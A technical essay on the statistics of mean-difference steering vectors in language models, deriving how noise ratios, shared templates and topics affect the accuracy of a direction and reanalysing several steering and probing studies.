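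Braun reran the experiment with subsets of 10 to 100 pairs to examine why some datasets converged faster than others, and coloured each curve by how well the behaviour responds to steering. Steerability was measured using the gap between the model's logits (raw scores) for the matching and non-matching answers. It is the slope of that gap as the steering multiplier goes from −1.5 to 1.5, averaged over 500 test questions. The more steerable behaviours generally converged faster, though this was a visual comparison of 36 curves without a test statistic.

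That measurement is *directional agreement*, the average cosine similarity between the individual difference vectors and their mean. Braun computed it from 250 pairs per behaviour. The individual vectors aligned well with the mean in the six most steerable datasets but were scattered in the six least steerable, where some were perpendicular to it. Across all 36 datasets, higher agreement had statistically significant correlations with a larger steering effect and with fewer test questions on which steering backfired.

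Under the noise model, directional agreement and speed of convergence both depend on the noise ratio $r$. A single difference vector is an average with $N = 1$, so its cosine with the true mean is about $1/\sqrt{1+r}$. An agreement of 0.5 corresponds to a noise ratio of 3, and then 28 pairs are enough for a cosine of 0.95. An agreement of 0.2 corresponds to a noise ratio of 24, and the same accuracy takes about 220 pairs. The fast convergence of datasets with high agreement therefore follows almost directly from the formulas. The formulas don't explain the link with steerability, because they don't involve the language model's output.

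In Braun's measurements, dividing the length of each difference vector by the length of the average vector separated the datasets by steerability, with larger values for the less steerable ones. The model predicts this, because the ratio is about $\sqrt{1+r}$ for a large sample. Dividing by the average length of the dataset's difference vectors instead made the distributions look alike. So the difference vectors of hard-to-steer behaviours differ from one another mostly in direction, and their lengths don't vary unusually.

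### Subsets drawn from their own reference

The convergence cosines overstate accuracy because the subsets come from the same 500 pairs as the reference. A subset of 100 makes up a fifth of the pairs averaged into the reference vector, so the noise in those pairs appears in both vectors and raises the cosine.

The size of the effect is easy to derive. Let the reference average $M$ pairs, and let the subset contain $n$ of them. If the two sets shared no pairs, the dot product between their noises would average zero. Here a fraction $n/M$ of the reference's noise is the subset's own noise, whose expected squared length is $r\lVert v\rVert^2/n$, so the expected dot product is $r\lVert v\rVert^2/M$. Adding the shared signal and dividing by the two lengths gives

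$$\cos(\bar d_n, \bar d_M) \approx \frac{1 + r/M}{\sqrt{1+r/n}\,\sqrt{1+r/M}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + r/M}{1 + r/n}} .$$

This is $\sqrt{1+r/M}$ times the cosine with the true mean. It reaches 1 when the subset is the whole reference, however noisy the reference is.

If a dataset's difference vectors have nothing in common, then $v = 0$, the noise ratio is infinite, and the formula becomes $\sqrt{n/M}$. With a 500-pair reference, subsets of 15, 100 and 150 pairs would have average cosines of 0.17, 0.45 and 0.55, even though there is no direction to find. A rising curve alone is therefore weak evidence of a shared direction, and cosines near 0.5 at 100 pairs would be no evidence of one.

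Most of Braun's datasets are far above that floor, but we can still correct for the overlap. The thesis reports cosines and not noise ratios, so what follows is a calculation from its 0.9 threshold rather than a result from it. For a behaviour that reaches exactly 0.9 at $n = 100$ with $M = 500$:

$$0.81\left(1 + \frac{r}{100}\right) = 1 + \frac{r}{500} \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{0.19}{0.0061} \approx 31 .$$

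The next table shows what a noise ratio of 31 implies for each way of measuring agreement.

| Pairs n | Cosine with the true mean | Cosine with the 500-pair reference | Split-half cosine, n pairs per half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 150 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 250 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

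At 100 pairs, the overlap adds only about 0.03 to the cosine, but it has a larger effect on the estimated number of pairs needed because the curve is flat in this region. This behaviour needs about 290 pairs to reach a true cosine of 0.95. Even the 500-pair reference is about 14 degrees from the true mean.

The threshold of 0.95 at 150 pairs is slightly stricter. A behaviour that just meets it has a noise ratio of about 24 and a true cosine of 0.93 at 150 pairs, and needs roughly 225 pairs to reach a true cosine of 0.95. So for behaviours near Braun's two thresholds, 150 pairs fall somewhat short of a true cosine of 0.95, and the default of 250 comes close to or just reaches it. Behaviours with more consistent difference vectors need fewer pairs, and the slowest of the 36 behaviours to settle need more.

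Splitting the pairs into two separate sets and taking the square root of the cosine between their mean-difference directions avoids this problem. With 500 pairs, this method can test set sizes up to 250. The overlapping comparison correctly measures only how much the direction would change if one used 100 of the 500 available pairs instead of all of them.

The correction also bears on a result from Braun and colleagues, who found that vectors from repeated samples of 200 to 500 pairs agreed above 0.99 for one prompt type. At a noise ratio of 31, two separate samples of 200 would agree at only 0.87, and two of 500 at 0.94. Overlap could explain some of the gap, since each dataset has 1,000 questions and two random samples of 500 would share about 250 of them. Some prompt types also have much less noise, which could explain another part. With an instruction before the question and no answer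 appended, Braun and colleagues found cosines above 0.95 at just 10 pairs in most datasets. The 0.99 figure probably doesn't hold for the noisier behaviours with appended answers. The formula does fit their small-sample finding well. They report that vectors from 5 to 30 samples varied so widely that differences between prompt types could not be seen, and the formula gives split-half cosines of 0.14 to 0.49 for those sizes.

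### Averaging only one side

Many directions are computed without pairs, often by comparing a few examples of a concept with a large set of unrelated texts. Most of the noise then comes from the few concept examples, so averaging over more unrelated texts removes little of it.

The relevant theorem comes from Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. A concept activation vector is a direction that separates examples of a concept, such as striped images, from random examples. One way to compute it is to subtract the mean activation of $N$ random examples from the mean activation of the concept examples. If the concept examples stay fixed and the random ones are independent draws, the total variance of the result is

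$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_z)$ is the total variance of a single random example's activation, summed over all its entries. Doubling $N$ halves the variance. The proof takes only a few lines: the fixed mean contributes no variance, and the variance of an average of $N$ independent draws is $1/N$ of the variance of one draw.

Wenkmann and Garreau checked this rate in models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. They varied $N$ from 10 to 300, computed 50 vectors at each size, and repeated the procedure ten times. The variance fell approximately as $1/N$ throughout, including for vectors that came from training a classifier instead of subtracting means. For a given amount of computing time, subtracting means gave the most stable vectors. The observed rate supports the $1/N$ in the formulas for pairs, which follow from the same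 argument with difference vectors in place of random examples.

The theorem measures only the variation due to the random examples, however. If someone else collected different concept examples, their mean would differ too. When both sides are independent samples, with $n$ concept examples and $N$ random ones, the total variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_x)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N},$$

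with $\Sigma_x$ for the concept examples. Increasing $N$ shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone. In a separate experiment Wenkmann and Garreau held the random side's protocol fixed and varied the number of concept examples, and the vectors became more stable as that number grew. They add that a larger concept set can still represent the concept badly.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* computes each word vector from a single activation for the word and a mean over many others. The vector for "bread" is the activation on "Tell me about bread" minus the mean over 100 other words. This method follows *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which subtracts the mean over other words in a random list and describes this as simple and effective across models.

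Suppose the word-specific noise in each activation has total variance $\sigma^2$. Subtracting the activation for a single baseline word from the activation for "bread" gives a vector with noise variance $2\sigma^2$. Subtracting the mean of 100 words instead gives $1.01\sigma^2$, and 1,000 words gives $1.001\sigma^2$. Averaging the baseline therefore removes about half of the noise, nearly all of it within the first few dozen words. The other half comes from the single activation for "bread". Also averaging over 100 different prompts about bread would reduce the total to $0.02\sigma^2$ if their noise were independent.

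A stability check that redraws the 100 baseline words would not reveal the remaining noise. The model's activation on "Tell me about bread" is the same every time, so each redraw would give almost the same vector, including anything peculiar to that prompt, such as how the tokenizer splits "bread" or one particular sense of the word. Detecting this noise would require varying that prompt.

How well a single prompt captures a concept depends on the concept. A word like "bread" leaves little room for variation, and most of what the prompt adds beyond the word is also in the baselines, so it cancels in the subtraction. One prompt is a much poorer sample of what people mean by a concept like honesty or deference to the user.

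### Signal-to-noise ratio and steerability

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison between noise and steerability to newer models. They used six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. For each dataset and layer they built a mean-difference vector from half of the data, measured steerability on the other half, and computed

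$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \bar d\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^+) + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

where the denominator adds the total variance of the positive activations to that of the negative ones. Across all models, this signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. Within single models the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, and it was still 0.74 after controlling for the layer or for the dataset. The result is thus not just a matter of a few easy datasets or a few good layers.

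To find out why the ratio predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations with a known correct direction. Each activation contained some amount of a target direction plus 20 to 120 other active features that served as noise, and each setting had 400 pairs. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the mean difference and the correct direction. It was almost unrelated to how much the features overlapped.

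We would expect this from the convergence formula. At a fixed 400 pairs, the cosine with the true mean is $1/\sqrt{1+r/400}$, which rises as the noise falls. If the two members of an artificial pair have independent background features, the denominator of the SNR is exactly the variance of the difference vectors, and the SNR is close to $1/r$. The experiment then confirms that the mean difference behaves as the model predicts when concepts are directions, but it doesn't test whether they are.

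For real contrast pairs, the SNR and $1/r$ can differ greatly, because the SNR uses the variance within each class and doesn't account for the benefit of pairing. In the earlier model, the context contributes $b_i$ to both members of a pair. Suppose $v$ has squared length 1, the contexts have total variance 20, and the pair-specific noise $e_i$ has total variance 5 and is unrelated to the contexts. The negative activations then have variance 20 and the positive ones 25, so the SNR is about 1/45. The contexts cancel in the difference vectors, so the noise ratio $r$ is 5 and $1/r$ is 1/5.

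Reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes 46 pairs when the positive and negative sides use the same questions, and about 420 when they use different ones. The larger figure comes from a noise ratio of 45, so applying that ratio to matched pairs would overestimate how many are needed.

The SNR has a second bias. Its numerator is the squared length of a sample mean, which includes noise that averaging hasn't removed. This noise inflates the ratio when there are few pairs, so SNRs from datasets of different sizes aren't quite comparable. Subtracting the noise's expected contribution, $(A - B)/n$ in the earlier notation, from the numerator would fix this.

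Neither problem undermines the SNR as a predictor of steerability, which is what Bhattarai and Alhanai designed it to be. They also tested directional agreement, which does use the pairing, and it predicted steerability about as well. Its ordinary correlation with steerability ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 and was lower than the SNR's in five of the six models, but its rank correlation was slightly higher in all six. Directional agreement is more useful for deciding how many pairs to collect because it converts directly into a noise ratio.

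Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that the evidence is correlational and covers only multiple-choice questions. They favour the explanation that a high SNR means the mean difference has recovered the correct direction. This may not fully explain the results. If it did, collecting more pairs should improve the behaviours that steer badly, but at a noise ratio of 31, 250 pairs already give a cosine of 0.94 with the true mean, so most of the estimation error has gone. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, steering barely changed between 160 pairs and the full training set.

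Adding more pairs brings $\bar d$ closer to $v$ but doesn't change the noise ratio $r$, which describes how much the questions differ from one another. With a noise ratio of 31, even the exact true mean is about 80 degrees away from a typical single difference vector, so it would still be a poor match for what changes in the model on any one question.

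## Templates and topics as separate sources of error

The convergence formulas assumed that the noise in each pair is independent, which isn't true of pairs that share a template, such as the judge and teenager pairs in row B of the formal-tone grid. To see how much this matters, we have to split the noise by what the pairs have in common.

### Splitting the difference vector

Let $d_{tq}$ be the difference vector for template $t$ filled with topic $q$, and write it as

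$$d_{tq} = v + a_t + b_q + e_{tq}.$$

Here $v$ is the mean over all the templates and topics one might have used. The template effect $a_t$ is what template $t$ adds regardless of topic, and the topic effect $b_q$ is what topic $q$ adds regardless of template. The interaction $e_{tq}$ is what the combination of template $t$ and topic $q$ adds beyond those two effects. For example, a judge explaining a late parcel might bring in consumer law, which neither the judge template nor the parcel topic does by itself.

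All three effects average to zero over the population and are unrelated to each other. Call their total variances $\sigma_T^2$, $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_{TQ}^2$. In a *crossed design*, which combines each of $T$ templates with each of $Q$ topics, the average is

$$\bar d = v + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t a_t + \frac{1}{Q}\sum_q b_q + \frac{1}{TQ}\sum_{t,q} e_{tq}.$$

Each $a_t$ occurs in $Q$ pairs, but it is the same vector every time, so only $T$ different vectors are available to cancel each other. The topic effects have $Q$ different vectors and the interactions have $TQ$. Since the variance of an average of independent draws falls in proportion to their number, the error variance is

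$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \bar d - v\rVert^2 = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_{TQ}^2}{TQ}.$$

If we keep the templates and add topics, the second and third terms shrink towards zero but the first stays the same, so the error can't fall below $\sigma_T^2/T$ however many topics we add. Similarly, if we keep the topics and add templates, the error can't fall below $\sigma_Q^2/Q$.

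Many datasets aren't full grids. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, proves a version for any pattern of combinations. If template $t$ occurs in $n_t$ of the $N$ pairs and topic $q$ in $n_q$, the error variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2\sum_t n_t^2 + \sigma_Q^2\sum_q n_q^2 + N\sigma_{TQ}^2}{N^2}.$$

A full grid gives the previous formula. In a *fully varied design*, the other extreme, every pair has its own template and its own topic. All the counts are then 1, so the error is the total variance divided by $N$, as it was for independent pairs.

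### Older versions of the problem

Psychologists ran into this problem with words. Suppose an experimenter times people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs. If the analysis treats the people as a sample but the words as fixed, quirks of those 40 words can look like a general difference between nouns and verbs. Herbert H. Clark of Stanford University called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in a 1973 critique of language statistics in psychology. The remedy is to treat the words as *random effects*, meaning a sample from the larger population the conclusion is meant to cover.

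Brain-imaging researchers have the same problem with pictures. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that few people would trust a comparison between five highly variable subjects and five others, yet many studies make essentially that comparison with stimuli. Experiments with prompt templates also commonly use five.

In survey research, the equivalent of a template is a village. Interviewing 100 people in each of five villages is cheaper than visiting 500 villages, but neighbours resemble each other. Lynn and Gabler give the standard correction, which Kish published in 1965. The variance of the mean is larger than it would be for independent respondents by a factor called the *design effect*,

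$$\text{deff} = 1 + (b-1)\rho,$$

where $b$ is the number of people per village and $\rho$ is the correlation between two people from the same one. Kish et al. (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, derive it by adding up the covariances within a cluster. For difference vectors, $b$ is the number of pairs per template and $\rho$ is the template's share of the total variance. A modest $\rho$ can do a lot of damage when $b$ is large. With $\rho = 0.1$ and 100 pairs per template, the variance is almost eleven times what it would be for independent pairs.

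In language model benchmarks, more test items can likewise remove only part of the error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies tests scored by a language model, calls running more items "futile" against one component of the error.

### The shares in a 5 by 100 grid

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of these variances for concept directions. Rank-1 steering means adding a single vector. The study covers 20 concepts, including humour, hedging, sycophancy and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

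Robertson and colleagues had GPT-5 write five pairs of contrasting prompts (the templates) and 100 questions (the topics) for each concept. Each model studied answered every question under both prompts of every pair. They averaged the model's activations over the tokens of each answer and subtracted one average from the other, which gave 500 difference vectors per concept and layer. They then rescaled these vectors to length 1 and ran an analysis of variance. On average over models, concepts and layers, the prompt pair accounted for 16% of the variance, the question for 42%, and the interaction between them for 42%.

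The error of the average depends on how much individual difference vectors scatter and on how many templates and topics were averaged over. These shares describe only the scatter, so templates could have the smallest share and still not be the smallest source of error. Robertson and colleagues don't calculate the error of the average, so what follows is derived from their shares.

The first step is to turn the shares into variances. The shares are labelled $\eta^2$, which normally means shares of the sum of squares, and a sum of squares grows with the number of independent comparisons it includes (the degrees of freedom). Five templates allow four comparisons and 100 topics allow 99. If neither templates nor topics had any effect, noise alone would produce a template share of 0.008 and a topic share of 0.20. The observed template share of 0.16 is therefore about 20 times its noise level,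 and the observed topic share is about twice its noise level.

The usual correction divides each share by its degrees of freedom to get a mean square, and then subtracts the noise that the interaction contributes:

$$\sigma_{TQ}^2 \propto \frac{0.42}{396} = 0.00106, \qquad \sigma_T^2 \propto \frac{0.16/4 - 0.00106}{100} = 0.00039, \qquad \sigma_Q^2 \propto \frac{0.42/99 - 0.00106}{5} = 0.00064 .$$

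*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) applies the same procedure to a grid that includes prompt templates, starting from the highest-order interaction and working down. The grid has only one observation per cell, so that interaction also contains any leftover error.

Rescaled so that the total variance of a single difference vector is 100, the components are 18.7 for templates, 30.5 for topics and 50.8 for the interaction. The error variance of the average over the whole grid is then

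$$\frac{18.7}{5} + \frac{30.5}{100} + \frac{50.8}{500} = 3.73 + 0.31 + 0.10 = 4.14 .$$

The five templates account for about 90% of the error in the average direction, even though they are the smallest source of scatter, because the average includes only five of them.

### Spending a fixed number of pairs

The next table applies the same three components to other designs.

| Design | Pairs | Template term | Topic term | Interaction term | Error variance |
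|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 templates × 100 topics | 500 | 3.73 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 4.14 |
| 5 templates × 1,000 topics | 5,000 | 3.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.77 |
| 10 templates × 100 topics | 1,000 | 1.87 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 2.22 |
| 10 templates × 50 topics | 500 | 1.87 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| 22 templates × 23 topics | 506 | 0.85 | 1.33 | 0.10 | 2.27 |
| 50 templates, 10 new topics for each | 500 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
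| A new template and topic for every pair | 500 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Using ten times as many questions cuts the error variance by about 9%. Doubling the number of templates instead cuts it by about 46% and requires only a fifth as many pairs as the larger question set. A 22 by 23 grid does nearly as well as the grid with doubled templates, using half as many pairs.

For a full grid with a fixed number of pairs, the error is smallest when $T/Q = \sigma_T^2/\sigma_Q^2$, which here gives about 18 templates and 28 topics. The error changes little near this optimum, so the 22 by 23 grid has nearly the same error, and rough estimates of the variance components are enough to choose a sensible shape.

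Any full grid has more error than a fully varied design with the same number of pairs, though, because a grid reuses its topics as well as its templates. The 500 fully varied pairs have about a twentieth of the error of the 5 by 100 grid. The 500 pairs in that grid give about the same error as 24 pairs that each have their own template and topic.

A grid makes it possible to estimate the components in the table separately. In a fully varied set, every pair differs in both template and topic, so there is no way to tell which of them causes the scatter. Good templates are also harder to write and check than topics. The design with 50 templates and ten new topics for each is a reasonable compromise, since it gets most of the benefit of full variation with a tenth of the templates.

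### Why the error is easy to miss

Ordinary stability checks don't detect the template term. Suppose someone splits the 500 pairs in the 5 by 100 grid at random and compares the two halves' averages. Both halves contain all five templates, so their averages share the same template error.

For example, with a noise ratio of 10, the two halves would have a cosine similarity of about 0.97. Given that similarity, the formula for independent pairs would put the full average within 7 degrees of the true mean, but the actual angle would be about 33 degrees.

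The ordinary *bootstrap* fails for the same reason. It estimates error bars by drawing pairs with replacement many times and measuring how much the average varies. By Owen's second lemma, its expected estimate of the error variance for this grid is 0.19 instead of 4.14. The motivating example in Owen's paper, the Netflix dataset, is even more extreme. It has over 100 million film ratings, but a typical rating shares its film with about 56,000 others.

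Owen recommends the *pigeonhole bootstrap*, which resamples templates and topics separately and keeps the pairs whose template and topic were both drawn. In large datasets it slightly overestimates the error. With five templates the estimate would probably be somewhat low, because resampling five templates with replacement reproduces only four-fifths of their variance on average, but it would at least be the right order of magnitude.

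### How far to trust the 90%

The calculation assumes the published shares are sums of squares. If they were already corrected variance components, the templates would still account for 86% of the error.

A more serious concern is that each concept has only five templates. For a single measured number, a variance estimated with four degrees of freedom has a 95% interval from about a third of the estimate to eight times it. The estimates here are a bit more precise, because each variance sums over many dimensions and the average share covers 20 concepts with separate templates. Even at the low end of that interval, templates would account for about three-quarters of the error. The template share would have to be about 0.02 instead of 0.16 for them to account for only half. The ranking of the error sources is therefore fairly safe on average, but the figure for any one concept is not.

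Averaging over layers also hides variation. People steer at one layer, where the templates may matter much more or less than the average suggests. The results are similar across the three models, however, with template shares of 0.14, 0.18 and 0.16. The same calculation attributes 89% to 92% of the error in each model to the templates.

GPT-5 wrote all five templates for each concept from one definition, so anything those templates have in common counts as part of $v$. Templates from a more varied set of authors would probably differ more, and the true template variance may therefore be larger than these shares indicate.

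A second crossed design, which varied the templates more deliberately, does show a much larger template effect. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions for *evaluation awareness*, a model's sense that it is being tested, in ten small open models. Each direction contrasts a prompt that announces an evaluation with one that reads like ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and combined them into 36 "wrappers" around identical task texts.

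Two directions computed from the same wrapper but separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wrappers averaged 0.375. Noël attributes 27% of the variation in direction to what all wrappers share, 40% to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. The 0.375 average is raised by the two in seven comparisons in which the wrappers have one framing in common. For wrappers that share neither framing, Noël's percentages imply a cosine of only about 0.27.

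Given these shares, reusing framings in a grid makes the average less accurate. If the framings are typical of what people might write, the average over all 36 wrappers would have a cosine of about 0.83 with the mean over all such framings, because the grid has only six framings per side. Thirty-six wrappers with no framing in common would reach about 0.97.

The topics contributed almost nothing to the error in this experiment, and the direction from a single task had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction from the full set. This follows from how the pairs were built, since both sides contain the same task text, which largely cancels. When Noël repeated the measurement on another researcher's contrast set, in which the wording varies from item to item, the direction from one item had a cosine of only 0.14 with the full-set direction.

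Noël used the directions to compare four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and calculated a reliability coefficient, which is 1 when differences in the models' scores reflect only the models and 0 when they reflect only the choice of wrapper and tasks. With one wrapper, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited tasks would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541. The coefficient for the full design was 0.257, but treating the 36 wrappers as independent draws instead of a six-by-six grid inflated it to 0.629. The exact values depend heavily on the models. In a later run on the OLMo-2 family, the interaction between wrapper and model was only about twice as large as the interaction between task and model, compared with 13 times as large in Qwen2.5.

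### Concept granularity

Robertson and colleagues were less interested in the error of the average than in why some concepts are harder to steer than others. Their explanation uses two averages of cosine similarities between difference vectors. The first, $A$, covers all pairs of difference vectors for a concept. The second, $\gamma$, covers only those that share a question and differ in template. *Concept granularity* is the ratio

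$$G = \frac{\gamma}{A},$$

averaged over layers. They compute it at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. A high value means that the templates agree on a direction for any one question, but this direction rotates from question to question. One vector then has to be a compromise between questions.

To measure steering, they had a language model grade the steered answers from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence, and averaged the two grades. An automatic search tried 50 combinations of layer and strength per run. Across the 60 combinations of model and concept, granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best score found and 0.44 with the number of trials needed to reach 95% of that score. Within each model, rank correlations between granularity and the best score, recomputed from the published tables, are between about −0.4 and −0.5, so differences between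 the models don't explain the pooled result. But granularity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in scores. The agreement $A$ is useful for choosing the layer. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest $A$ cut the average number of trials from 13.7 to 8.2.

Granularity below 1, however, indicates that templates matter much more than questions. Grouping by question then lowers the agreement, because vectors that share a question always come from different templates, whereas about a fifth of all the other comparisons involve the same template. For a 5 by 100 grid, granularity falls below 1 exactly when the question's share of the sum of squares is under about 0.2, which means the template variance is more than about five times the topic variance.

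Half of the 20 concepts in Gemma 3 27B have an average granularity below 1, as do nine in Gemma 2 2B and two in Llama 3.3 70B. For these concepts, at least at some layers, the difference vectors at the end of the prompt vary much more across templates than across questions. This doesn't conflict with the shares of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42, which describe activations over the answers. But a low granularity doesn't mean that all the difference vectors agree. "Hallucinating" has the lowest value in both Gemma models, and Robertson and colleagues also found the clearest split among the five templates for this concept.

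### Attempted repairs

Robertson and colleagues conclude that rotation between questions is the limiting factor and that prompt variance is too small to matter. They tested this by building three alternative vectors for eight concepts in Gemma 3 27B.

| Repair | Change in steering score |
|---|---|
| Give less weight to templates with large interactions | +0.1 |
| Drop the template with the largest interaction | −0.7 |
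| Use the main axis along which the questions' average directions differ | −18.8 |

The reweighted vector had a cosine above 0.99 with the ordinary average, so it could hardly have steered differently. Reweighting the same five templates also gives little evidence about the value of adding a sixth. Under the error formula, dropping a random template from the grid raises the error variance by 23%. The loss of 0.7 points out of 100 from dropping one template is consistent with that, although the loss is close to zero and the researchers dropped the worst template, not a random one.

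The third repair subtracts the overall mean from each question's average, then extracts its axis by singular value decomposition. The subtraction removes the common direction and leaves the variation between questions, so it isn't surprising that this axis was nearly perpendicular to the ordinary vector (cosines of 0.04 to 0.12) and failed to produce the concept. The algebra of averages is better support than this experiment for the argument that no single vector can fit every question.

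Template disagreement did matter for a few concepts. Another method keeps only the largest group of templates whose average directions all agree at 0.7 or more. For "hallucinating" in Gemma 2 2B, this dropped two of the five templates and raised the score by 3.2 points. In Gemma 3 27B, it dropped a different pair and made steering slightly worse. A short pilot test favored the method for only six of the 60 combinations.

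### Two different errors

Both conclusions can be right, because one concerns the error of the average and the other concerns how well any single direction fits each context. Take a new pair, with a new template and topic, and ask how far its difference vector lies from the average. In the units of the table, the expected squared distance is

$$\underbrace{100}_{\text{scatter around } v} + \underbrace{4.14}_{\text{error of the average}} .$$

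The first term, which is the limit Robertson and colleagues describe, would remain even if we knew $v$ exactly. Topics and interactions make up 81% of it. More templates reduce only the second term. Replacing the 5 by 100 grid with 500 fully varied pairs would lower the total from 104.1 to 100.2, or about 4%, which would be hard to see in a steering score.

Braun compared seven prompt types and likewise concluded that the dataset matters more for reliable steering than the template does. The prompt types produced different directions, but these steered about equally well on average, and a dataset that was hard to steer with one prompt type tended to be hard to steer with all of them.

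The error of the average matters more when the direction is the result, for instance when someone compares it between models, checks whether two concepts share a direction, or uses it as a probe on differently worded text. With the noise ratio of 10 assumed earlier, the average over the 5 by 100 grid is 33 degrees from $v$, and the average over 500 fully varied pairs is 8 degrees away.

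## Whether different templates give the same direction

The *agreement between templates* is the cosine similarity between the directions computed separately for each template, with each direction averaged over many topics. It measures the template effect directly, whereas splitting the variance of the 5 by 100 grid measured it indirectly. This agreement can be low even when the split-half cosine within each template is close to 1.

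In the notation of the crossed design, the average for template $t$ approaches $v + a_t$ as the number of topics grows. Two templates have $v$ in common but unrelated template effects, so

$$\cos(\bar d_A, \bar d_B) \approx \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_T^2/\lVert v\rVert^2} .$$

Adding topics can't raise the agreement above this value. If the value is 0.4, the template variance is 1.5 times the squared length of $v$, and the direction from any one template has a cosine of about 0.63 with $v$, or an angle of about 51 degrees.

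With finitely many pairs, sampling noise lowers the measured agreement below that limit. If the two templates use separate topics, the measured value is the limit multiplied by $\sqrt{s_A s_B}$, where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the split-half cosines within each template for the same number of pairs. For example, if both split-half cosines are 0.9, a measured agreement of 0.4 corrects to $0.4/0.9 \approx 0.44$. If the corrected agreement is still low, the templates really give different directions.

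### Braun's seven prompt types

Braun's seven prompt types combine three optional parts: an instruction before the question, five worked examples, and an answer appended after it. The eighth combination, with none of the three, would make the positive and negative prompts identical. Each direction is an average over 250 pairs. For corrigibility, the positive instruction asks the model to respond as someone willing to accept changes to its core goals, and the five examples show answers of that kind. The negative instruction and examples discourage corrigibility. If the prompt has an appended answer, the activation comes from the answer token. Otherwise it comes from the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

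Only the prompts with an instruction and no appended answer passed a cosine of 0.95 with 10 pairs on most datasets. If the reference was the same 500-pair one as in the earlier convergence experiment, this implies a noise ratio of about 1 or less after allowing for the overlap, far below the 31 calculated earlier for a behaviour that converged more slowly.

Directions from different prompt types agreed much less well. The table groups the cosines that Braun and colleagues report.

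| Prompt types compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Both have an appended answer, and both also have an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| Both have an appended answer, but one has nothing else | as low as 0.25 |
| Neither has an appended answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| Only one has an appended answer | as low as 0.07 |

Sampling noise explains little of the difference between templates. Even at a noise ratio of 31, the split-half cosine for 250 pairs is 0.89, so correcting for noise would raise a cosine of 0.44 to no more than about 0.5.

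The clearest case of templates giving different directions is "instruction" versus "instruction plus five examples". Both use the same instruction and the activation just before the answer, and both directions settle with very few pairs. Yet the cosine between the two directions is at most 0.44, so they are at least 64 degrees apart.

Braun suggests that the appended answer causes some of the differences, because producing an answer requires different computations from producing the token after it. That would explain the very low cosines in the last row of the table, but it can't explain the third row, where all the prompts stop just before the answer.

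Appending an answer to both prompt types also seems to make their directions more similar. Directions from prompts with an instruction, examples or both agree at 0.32 to 0.44 without an appended answer and at 0.61 to 0.86 with one. This is probably because the difference vector then includes the difference between the matching and non-matching answers, and all three types use the same answers. Some of the higher agreement may therefore come from the shared answers rather than a shared representation of the behaviour.

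### Why a repeated instruction converges quickly

According to Braun, convergence is fast because the individual difference vectors agree more closely when the prompts contain an instruction or examples. One possible reason is that these prompts bring out the behaviour more consistently. Another is that every pair repeats the same instructions.

Like any shared template, the instructions add the same unintended differences to every pair, for instance in vocabulary or tone. Call their contribution $u$, and let $v$ now stand for the concept alone. The difference vector is then

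$$d_i = v + u + e_i ,$$

and the average approaches $v + u$ instead of $v$. The noise ratio becomes

$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_i\rVert^2}{\lVert v + u\rVert^2} .$$

If $u$ is large and roughly perpendicular to $v$, it increases the denominator without changing the numerator. The pairs then look more consistent, even though the estimate of the concept is worse.

Suppose $v$ has length 1, the pair-specific noise has total variance 10, and the instruction adds a perpendicular $u$ of length 3:

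| | Without $u$ | With $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise ratio | 10 | 1 |
| Cosine with its own long-run average, 10 pairs | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Cosine with the concept $v$, 10 pairs | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Cosine with the concept $v$, 1,000 pairs | 0.995 | 0.32 |

With the instruction, the direction passes 0.95 at 10 pairs, as in Braun's experiment, but it converges to one 72 degrees from the concept. A second instruction with an unrelated $u$ of the same length would converge just as fast, and the two directions would have a cosine of 0.1.

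Appending an answer slows convergence because the changing answer letters add noise to the numerator. Braun generally found this slowdown, although the instruction-based types with an appended answer still had cosines above 0.8 on every dataset, even for small subsets.

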